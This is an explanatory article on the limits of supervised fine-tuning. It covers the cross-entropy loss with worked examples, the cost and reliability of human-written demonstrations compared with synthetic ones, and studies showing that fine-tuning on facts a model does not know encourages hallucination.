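# Limits of supervised fine-tuning data and the cross-entropy objective for language models

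## How cross-entropy training works, from web text to demonstrations

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The larger models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

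Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which takes most of the computation. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, learning to predict each next token. A pretrained model is good at continuing documents. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) therefore trains the model further on prompts paired with example answers, called demonstrations, which people or other models have written.

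Pretraining on web text and fine-tuning on demonstrations both use the cross-entropy loss. This method is simple and has greatly improved language models, but it has limits. Good demonstrations are expensive, and many tasks have no single right answer. The loss doesn't account for how serious an error is. A model that learns by reproducing text also learns the toxicity, bias and falsehoods in it.

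### The loss on one answer

Let x be the prompt and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the reference answer, meaning the one answer that the training data treats as correct. The loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without bound as the probability approaches 0. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the SFT loss in this form, averaged over all pairs in the dataset, and calls it negative log-likelihood, another name for cross-entropy. Developers usually report the average per token. In pretraining there is no prompt, and the y's are the tokens of the document.

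Suppose the question is "Which sea does the Danube flow into?", the reference answer is "The Black Sea", and each word counts as one token. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, then "Black" 0.8 and "Sea" 0.9, the token losses in natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11. They add up to 1.02, or 0.34 per token. The total is also minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so lowering the loss is the same as making the reference answer more probable. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) interprets the total loss as a file size. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits needed to store the text for someone who has the same model, which is about 1.5 bits for the Danube answer.

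*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar numbers from a real run, in which a group at Amazon fine-tuned an open model on 9 million examples. The loss per token fell from 0.84 to 0.34. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 43% to 71%.

The one difference from pretraining is that SFT developers commonly leave the prompt out of the sum, since the model doesn't need to learn to write the user's questions. In Rufus-Air, only the assistant's words counted, which made up 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens. Because the sum runs over tokens, long answers weigh more than short ones. Mathematics and coding-agent data made up 19% of the Rufus-Air examples but 49% of the tokens that counted.

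### What one update does

The model does not produce probabilities directly. At each position it computes a score zₖ for every token k in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Putting this into the loss and differentiating gives a very short result. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is

- pₖ − 1 for the token that actually comes next,
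- pₖ for every other token.

Training moves against the derivative. It pushes the score of the actual next token up, and pushes hardest when the model had thought that token unlikely. Every other score goes down in proportion to the probability that the model had given it. Suppose that at the first position of the Danube answer the model considers only three openings, and suppose training could change the scores directly, by the full size of the derivative:

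| First token | Probability before | Derivative | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The (actual) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| It | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.18 |
| Black | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |

The loss at this position falls from 0.69 to 0.38. In practice, training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes the scores, and takes far smaller steps, each averaged over many examples. The model uses the same weights for every position and every prompt, so an update from an example about the Danube also shifts its answers to other questions. This allows the model to generalise, but it also means that a bad example can worsen answers on distant subjects.

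The token "It" lost probability in the table, although "It flows into the Black Sea" is a good answer. The derivative depends only on the model's probabilities and the identity of the reference token, not on whether an alternative was right, harmless or dangerous.

In the formula, the probability of yₜ is conditional on y₁ to yₜ₋₁, the earlier tokens of the reference answer. When the model learns to predict "Sea", its input is the question followed by "The Black", even if it would have begun its own answer with "It" or named the wrong sea. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. It makes training fast because the whole answer is known in advance, so the computer can work on all positions at once. When the model is in use, there is no reference answer and it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes, so errors can build up.

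### The best possible model copies its data

What would a perfect score look like? Let q be the distribution of the data, meaning how often each answer follows a given prompt, and p the distribution of the model. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log(q/p).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the answers are. No model can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. So the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability it has in the data.

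Suppose 10% of the demonstrations for some kind of question are poor, and nothing in the prompts indicates which. For simplicity, assume there are only two possible answers, one good and one poor. A model that gives the poor answer 10% of the time has an expected loss of 0.325, which is the entropy and therefore the minimum. A model that gives it only 1% of the time is a better assistant but has a higher loss, 0.470. A model that never gives it has an infinite loss. Training on this data pushes the model towards the 10% rate, at which a user who asks ten such questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one poor answer.

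The result holds for each prompt separately. If all the poor demonstrations concerned tax law, the ideal copy would answer tax questions badly every time and everything else well. The developer can also choose how to draw answers from the finished model. In the two-answer case, always taking the most probable token would remove the poor answer completely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) chose this setting for their final evaluations in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* because it worked better than more random sampling. They also warn that some ways of favouring probable text, such as beam search, can produce repetition. Favouring probable text also doesn't help when the flawed answer is the more common one.

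A developer can also change the data during training. The K2 Team first ran SFT on all the demonstrations they had generated, without checking them for correctness. They then repeated only the correct ones in a final phase with a falling learning rate. In terms of the formula, they replaced the distribution the model learns to copy with a better one.

Actual models do not reach the minimum, and in pretraining they stay some way above it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of successive OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, held out of training. Because the sample's entropy is fixed, any fall in the loss is a fall in the divergence, which means the model has become a closer copy of the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham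 (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

In SFT, how closely a model matches the demonstrations can be a poor guide to how good an assistant it is. When Chang and colleagues trained on their examples a second and third time, the training loss kept dropping but scores on separate tests stayed flat, so they carried forward a model from about halfway through the run. In the work that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the validation loss, which is the loss on examples kept out of training, began to get worse after one pass through the demonstrations. Human ratings of the answers kept improving, and the team trained for sixteen passes.

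### Where the list of limits comes from

Stiennon and colleagues, who were training models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, gave an early account of the mismatch between making human-written text likely and producing output that people judge to be good. They named three causes. The loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. It rewards the model for putting probability on all demonstrations, including low-quality ones, as in the 10% case above. Quality can also suffer when the model continues from its own text.

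Many students learn about the limits of instruction fine-tuning from CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing. In *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and DPO/RLHF*, Sharma calls one limit obvious, that correct answers are expensive to collect, and lists three subtler ones. The first is that open-ended tasks, such as writing a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no right answer. The second is that training penalises all token-level mistakes equally, though some are worse than others. In the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show", for example, replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" would be a small slip, while replacing it with "musical" would be a plain error. The third is that people write suboptimal answers. *Learning from Human Feedback*, Yang's slides for another Stanford course, repeats the list without that last item and credits the 2023 CS224N lecture.

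These are teaching slides, and they list the limits without measurements. "Equally" also needs qualifying, because the loss at a position varies with the probability of the reference token. In the Danube example, two thirds of the loss came from the word "The". The loss does not depend on which wrong tokens received the rest of the probability, or on what harm they would do. The cost of data differs from the other limits because it does not follow from a formula and can change with the market and the technology. According to the same lecture, bigger models can generate the demonstrations, and fine-tuning on instructions does not need many of them.

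Toxicity, bias and falsehood follow from the same mathematics when q is web text, though they are not on the slide. Ouyang and colleagues write that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

### Training on scored answers

The main alternatives to SFT are forms of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training updates it according to a score for each. The simplest RL update is close to the one in the table above, except that the tokens come from the model itself and the score of the whole answer determines how far, and in which direction, their probabilities move.

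In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues started with SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict which of two answers a labeller would prefer. Finally, the team used RL to train the language model to write answers to new prompts that the reward model would score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues had used an earlier version of this procedure to produce summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written references.

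The developer doesn't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. Chang and colleagues had their model write sixteen solutions to each reasoning problem. Software scored each solution 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running a checking program. For programming tasks, the code scored 1 only if it passed every selected test. Each problem needs a final answer or a set of tests, but nobody has to write out the solution. The problems must also be of the right difficulty, because the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score.

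RL has not replaced SFT. For the largest K2-Horizon model, training after the pretraining and intermediate stages took 13.3 days, of which SFT took 8.6, or about 65%. The team ran SFT last to close gaps that remained after RL, training for 330 billion tokens on demonstrations mainly from two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. These are elapsed times, which understate the compute RL used because several RL runs went on in parallel.

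The share of compute spent on SFT and RL varies widely between projects. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted about 18,000 GPU hours for SFT and 96,000 for RL in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the opposite balance, with about 17,200 GPU hours for SFT and 763 for the RL run behind the released model. Some developers alternate between the two methods. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, RL, a second round of SFT on the RL model's best answers, and then RL again.

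SFT can also produce strong results without RL. Before any RL, the Rufus-Air model solved 90.8% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the official release of the same base model, which had been through RL, solved 84.2%. Rufus-Air scored lower than the official release on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, at 68.2% against 73.9%, but the first round of RL closed most of that gap.

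## What reliable demonstrations cost

The person writing a demonstration has to know what a good answer looks like. Almost any literate person can write a birthday message, but for a question about merger law, the developer needs a lawyer, and probably a second lawyer to check the answer.

### The price of one answer

Developers buy much of this work from suppliers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to train models for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. The supplier or the developer tests applicants and writes instructions, which might cover answer length and when to decline a request. A writer then drafts an answer, and a reviewer accepts it, sends it back or rejects it.

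Recruitment and instructions cost money too, but the developer can spread that over thousands of answers. For the rest, a rough formula for the price of one accepted demonstration is

price = h × (w + r) / (a × (1 − m)),

where h is the hourly pay, w and r are the hours spent on writing and review, a is the share of answers that pass review, and m is the share of the price that the supplier keeps. The formula assumes that writers get paid for rejected answers.

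PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The table applies two of these rates to an invented task that takes an hour to write and twenty minutes to review. In this example, one answer in five fails and the supplier keeps a third of the price, about the same share as Mercor.

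| Part of the price | Engineer, $120 an hour | Lawyer, $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the accepted answer | $120 | $400 |
| Reviewing it | $40 | $133 |
| Work on rejected answers | $40 | $133 |
| Supplier's share | $100 | $333 |
| Total (rounded) | $300 | $1,000 |

Writing the answer accounts for 40% of the total cost. The pass rate affects the price as much as the pay does. If two in five answers passed review instead of four in five, the price would double.

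### From forty contractors to an industry

In 2022 a leading laboratory needed only about 40 contractors to write the 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT and rank model answers for 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues hired them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They screened applicants on how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. At the prices in the table, the demonstrations would cost $3.9 million from engineers or $13 million from lawyers, but most of the prompts were everyday requests that did not require either profession.

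The results were good value, since labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That preference reflects the whole training procedure, including the rankings and RL, and not the demonstrations alone.

In January 2023, *TIME* reported that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for outsourced work that made ChatGPT less toxic, and OpenAI was criticized for it (Fortune, 2024). *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide for recruiters, put pay at $15 an hour for entry-level annotators and more than $500 for some experts. Developers now buy much harder work. The Kenyan workers were labelling toxic text, whereas a lawyer today may write or grade legal analysis, so these figures do not show how the price of any one task has changed.

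Mercor, founded in 2023, is the supplier with the best-documented finances. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors and that its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

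These numbers fit with what Mercor says it pays out. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If that is two thirds of revenue, yearly revenue is about $2.2 billion.

The same figures make the advertised rates look less typical. Four million dollars divided among 30,000 people is about $133 each per day, or a little over an hour's work at the engineers' top rate. Either most contractors work very short days or most earn far less than the advertised rates. The work is also unsteady. Mercor's co-founder counts more than five million experts in the company's network (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). If about 30,000 people are paid on a given day, less than 1% of the network is earning money that day. Investors still expect demand to last,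 and in November 2026 they put $750 million into the company at a valuation of $20 billion.

Surge has published less. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, reported that the company was profitable and had yearly revenue of more than $1 billion. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025, but this figure deserves less weight because it can't be traced to an original source.

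The most quoted estimate is that each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data from people, a figure Lu takes from a 2025 investigation by *TIME*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a lower figure, an OpenAI forecast of $500 million for training data in a single year. The figures may differ partly because of what each includes.

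All of these sums cover more than demonstrations. Foody describes a business that also sells evaluations and simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, and experts often grade a model's answers or write the rubrics for grading them. The market for expert work could therefore grow while demonstrations become a smaller part of it.

### Why nobody commissions pretraining text

By the standards of pretraining, a billion dollars a year buys very little text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the datasets behind 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They chose low numbers on purpose. Their writer produces 30 words a minute, an unhurried typing speed that leaves almost no time for thought, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At those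 rates,

- 30 × 60 = 1,800 words an hour;
- $3.85 / 1,800 = $0.00214 a word;
- $0.00214 × 1,000,000,000,000 = about $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

If a token averages three quarters of a word, a common rule of thumb for English, the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train the largest K2-Horizon model would cost about $24 billion.

The cost of the Encyclopaedia Britannica suggests that even this is far too low for good writing. The formula prices its 40 million words at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition, or about 80 cents a word, not counting printing. A trillion words at that price would cost $800 billion.

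Kandpal and Raffel found that the estimated cost of the data was at least ten times the cost of training for every model in their study. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. They also compared the cost of the data with the annual revenue of ten companies that train such models. The cost was more than a tenth of revenue for eight of the companies and exceeded revenue for three.

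Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers owe the writers compensation. Replacement cost is a debatable measure of how much they owe. People wrote most web pages for their readers, so an author might license an existing page for much less than it would cost to commission a new one. Publishers and platforms such as Reddit have signed licensing deals with AI companies. Replacement cost does convincingly explain why developers scrape pretraining text, but scraping also gives them text that nobody wrote or checked for that purpose.

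SFT needs so much less text than pretraining that developers can afford to commission some of it. If the 13,000 InstructGPT demonstrations had averaged 200 words, typing them would have cost about $5,600 at Kandpal and Raffel's rates. Almost all of what developers pay for a demonstration goes toward knowing what to write and checking that it is correct.

### How reliable is the work?

Careful people often disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, where coin flips would give 50%. A separate group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. The researchers in an earlier summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed about 73% of the time, so the contractors agreed about as often as specialists had.

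An agreement rate of 72.6% could mean that each labeller is wrong about one time in six, if one answer in each pair really is better and labellers make mistakes independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability c, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². Setting this to 0.726 gives c of about 0.84. Taking the majority of three labellers would raise accuracy to about 93%, at three times the price.

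Extra votes help less when labellers disagree because they want different things, or when they make the same mistake. The agreement figures are also for comparisons, not demonstrations. Two people answering the same prompt will almost never write the same text, so a developer cannot check demonstrations by counting matches and has to pay someone to read them.

Chatbots have made demonstrations harder to check. A contractor who earns a fixed sum per answer can finish sooner by pasting in a model's output, leaving the developer paying human rates for synthetic data. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up the same year, asking workers not to use language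 models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate from about 30%.

These were anonymous workers on small, low-paid tasks, and the rate among vetted lawyers or physicists could be quite different. But the temptation to use a model has grown since 2023, because models write better answers and their text is harder to recognise. The practice also makes majority votes less reliable. If three annotators consult the same chatbot, they may all make the same error, and their agreement will look like evidence of quality.

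### What a fixed budget buys

If some data sold as human is actually synthetic, a developer might ask whether to buy synthetic data openly, at its much lower price. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by spending the same amount of money on each. Earlier comparisons had usually held the number of examples fixed, which hides the main advantage of synthetic data, its price.

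They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on preference data, in which each example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. They first used the preferred answers as demonstrations for ordinary SFT, then applied direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The two tasks were answering requests helpfully and summarising Reddit posts.

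The human examples came from existing datasets, and the team estimated their price at $1.30 each, based on a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples. For the synthetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations in the roles of randomly chosen personas and gave two candidate answers to the last message. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two answers 32 times, in random order, and a majority vote decided which was better. At commercial prices for running the models, a synthetic example cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation.

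Most of the budget for synthetic data also went to judging. Writing the conversations for the whole helpfulness dataset cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67.

Because of the price gap, the same budget buys very different amounts of data. The human counts below come from the experiment, and the synthetic counts are calculated from the price per example.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
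|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Each trained model answered 2,048 new prompts. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared every answer with a reference answer from the test set, and the win rate is how often it chose the trained model's answer.

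Synthetic data improved the models quickly and then stopped helping, with most of the gain in helpfulness coming from the first few hundred dollars. Between the $400 and $1,000 budgets, Olmo's win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that further examples from one small generator and one judge add less and less new information.

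The human data showed the opposite pattern. With up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compared assistant answers under explicit guidelines, the models stayed close to their starting performance. With $13,000 they improved a lot, and Llama and Qwen, but not Olmo, passed the best result from synthetic data. The team tested no helpfulness budget between these two amounts, so human data could catch up anywhere in that range.

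On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 0.59 with $13,000 of human data and 0.72 with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, but its win rate fell from 0.41 with no training to 0.20 with 230 human examples. It returned to 0.42 only at 6,000 examples and reached 0.53 with 12,000, which cost $15,600. A small dataset may damage a skill the model already has, and improving that skill may take a much larger one.

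When the team split $13,000 between the two sources, with at least 95% going to human data, the mixture's average result almost never beat that of the better source alone. Synthetic examples are so cheap that spending 90% of the budget on human data still buys fourteen synthetic examples for every human one.

The choice of human dataset also mattered a lot. Models trained on SHP, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, performed worse than before training in all three model families. Comments can score well because they are funny or visible, and their style differs from that of an assistant's answers. Filtering by topic and score did not close the gap.

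It is unclear how far these results carry over to demonstrations. The $1.30 covers a crowdworker's share of a comparison, but it would buy only about twelve seconds of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. The pattern held at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but expert work costs far more. At expert prices, synthetic data would be even cheaper by comparison, though an 8-billion-parameter generator may know too little to write useful answers on expert subjects. A stronger generator might raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve. The costs also exclude training the generator and the judge.

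Using a model as the final judge is another weakness, since such judges have known biases, such as favouring longer answers. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them on 72% and 76% of comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 80%. On summarisation, the judge agreed with them on 78% and 66%, and they agreed with each other on only 60%. In this small sample, then, the judge agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, which makes the large differences between sources believable and the small ones less so.

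### Are a thousand examples enough?

The cost per demonstration would hardly matter if a model needed only a few. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any RL. About three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human judges found LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. In a separate test, a smaller model did no better with 32,000 Stack Exchange examples than with 2,000.

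To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that SFT mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. Even at the lawyer's price in the first table, 1,000 demonstrations would cost only $1 million. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that writing examples of this quality takes a lot of effort and is hard to scale up.

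The InstructGPT project offers some evidence that the choice of examples matters more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about a million examples from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. On requests from users, these models did slightly worse than the one trained on contractors' demonstrations for 13,000 prompts.

Later work has narrowed LIMA's claim. LIMA had relied on general preference, but in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx used tests with definite answers. In mathematics, coding and other skills, scores kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the data brought a further but smaller gain. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement in competition mathematics from 1,000 problems with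 worked solutions, but their starting model already had strong mathematical training, and the solutions came from a more capable Google model.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A thousand examples can teach a model how to present what it already knows, and judges who compare answers to everyday questions will notice the difference. New or more dependable skills usually take more data, so developers in 2026 train on larger datasets. At $300 each, the 9 million examples for Rufus-Air would have cost $2.7 billion if people had written them, so datasets of this size are practical only if models write most of the answers.

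### Languages with little data

For many languages, the developer cannot easily buy good demonstrations, whether human-written or synthetic. More than 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was in English, and the model still sometimes followed instructions in other languages because what it had learned from English demonstrations carried over. This transfer works only if the model learned the other language in pretraining, which it may not have done if the web has little text in that language. Synthetic data is then poor because the model generating it doesn't know the language well either.

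*InstructLR* (2025) addresses this problem for Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde, three West African languages. Machine translation and ordinary synthetic data in such languages often lack fluency and even consistent spelling. In InstructLR, a language model drafts instructions and answers, an automatic check compares the drafts with retrieved reference material, and people who know the language validate the result. This produced 50,000 examples for each language.

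Typing 50,000 answers of 100 words each would take about 2,800 hours at Kandpal and Raffel's speed, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. At the $3.85 hourly wage, that would cost less than $11,000. It is harder to find people who write the language fluently, agree on its spelling and know the subject well enough to catch a model's mistakes. A developer who wants medical answers in Zarma needs reviewers who each meet all of these requirements, and cannot use a model to check the answers instead.

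## Demonstrations that go beyond what the model knows

Developers pay experts to write demonstrations because experts know things that other people don't. Often the model doesn't know these things either, and then even a fully correct demonstration can teach it to make things up. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it usually gives the right answer when asked.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the problem in a 2023 talk summarised by the technology site The Decoder. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". This fact appeared in pretraining, so the model only learns to state what it knows. Suppose another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", which never appeared in pretraining. The model then learns to produce an answer for which it has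 no basis.

The loss formula shows how this happens. Suppose a demonstration answers a question about when a small company was founded with the correct year, 1931, which the model doesn't know. Before training, the model has a 40% chance of replying "I don't know" and a 60% chance of naming a year, spread evenly over a hundred years. The correct year therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, and the loss is 5.1.

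About 4.6 of that loss comes from not knowing which year is right, and training can remove it only by teaching the model this one fact. The other 0.5 comes from the probability the model gives to replying "I don't know". Training can remove that part by teaching the model to always name a year when a question asks for one, which lowers the loss on every similar demonstration. The model will then also name a year for companies that the training data never mentions, and it will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

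Schulman also warned of the reverse error, in which training answers teach a model to withhold information it has. A contractor who doesn't know the founding year might write "I don't know". If the model does know the year, training on that answer makes the correct one less likely. In both cases the demonstration depends on what the writer knows, when it should depend on what the model knows, which the writer usually can't see.

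Leo Gao published a version of the argument in 2021. In a note written after ChatGPT's release, Goldberg (2023) similarly concluded that models of this kind need RL as well as demonstrations.

### Testing it with new facts

The first careful test came from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used short factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", and began by measuring which answers Google's PaLM 2-S model already knew. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, each containing four other questions with their answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

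- highly known, if the most probable answer was right in all ten prompts;
- maybe known, if it was right in some of them;
- weakly known, if only random samples were ever right;
- unknown, if no answer was right.

About 24% of the questions were highly known and 36% unknown. The team fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on questions that no training example answered. The test therefore measured how well the model could still use what it had learned in pretraining.

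The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the unknown facts. The drop is clearest where the team trained on one group at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

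| Training facts | All test questions, best point | All, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best point | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered them reliably before fine-tuning.

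Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the results from all their mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the dataset therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. On kinds of question absent from the training data, the coefficient on U was −3.0, so learning where unfamiliar places are located slightly worsened answers about who founded a company. The team interpreted this effect on unrelated questions as a sign that the model was learning to answer without a basis, as Schulman had argued.

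In ordinary use, the harm is smaller than in the row for unknown facts. About 36% of the examples in the natural mixture were unknown, and the model trained on it lost only 1.7 points between its best stopping point and the fiftieth pass. Few developers train for that long. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown examples from a dataset made almost no difference. But early stopping is harder when a dataset covers many tasks with different best stopping points. The experiment also used only one model and very short answers.

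### Guessing or forgetting?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy did not fall.

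They disagree with Schulman about the cause. If SFT taught a general habit of answering without knowledge, the names in the new facts shouldn't matter. To test this, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, its accuracy on facts it had known before fell by 39 points when the places had city-like names and by at most 4 when they had random identifiers.

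The team created intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of the city-like names with tokens from identifiers, then measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled those of real cities. For 10,000 facts, the loss of accuracy rose with the resemblance, from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate names and 10.3 for the most city-like names.

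Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple picture of the model as a memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a vector k, and each answer, such as Italy, has a vector u. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and each pair of angle brackets is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The first product is the usual effect of cross-entropy training, and the second determines how much of that effect carries over to the old fact. Because "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar vectors, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece. Training on a random identifier instead has an equally strong effect, but almost none of it carries over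 to Milan.

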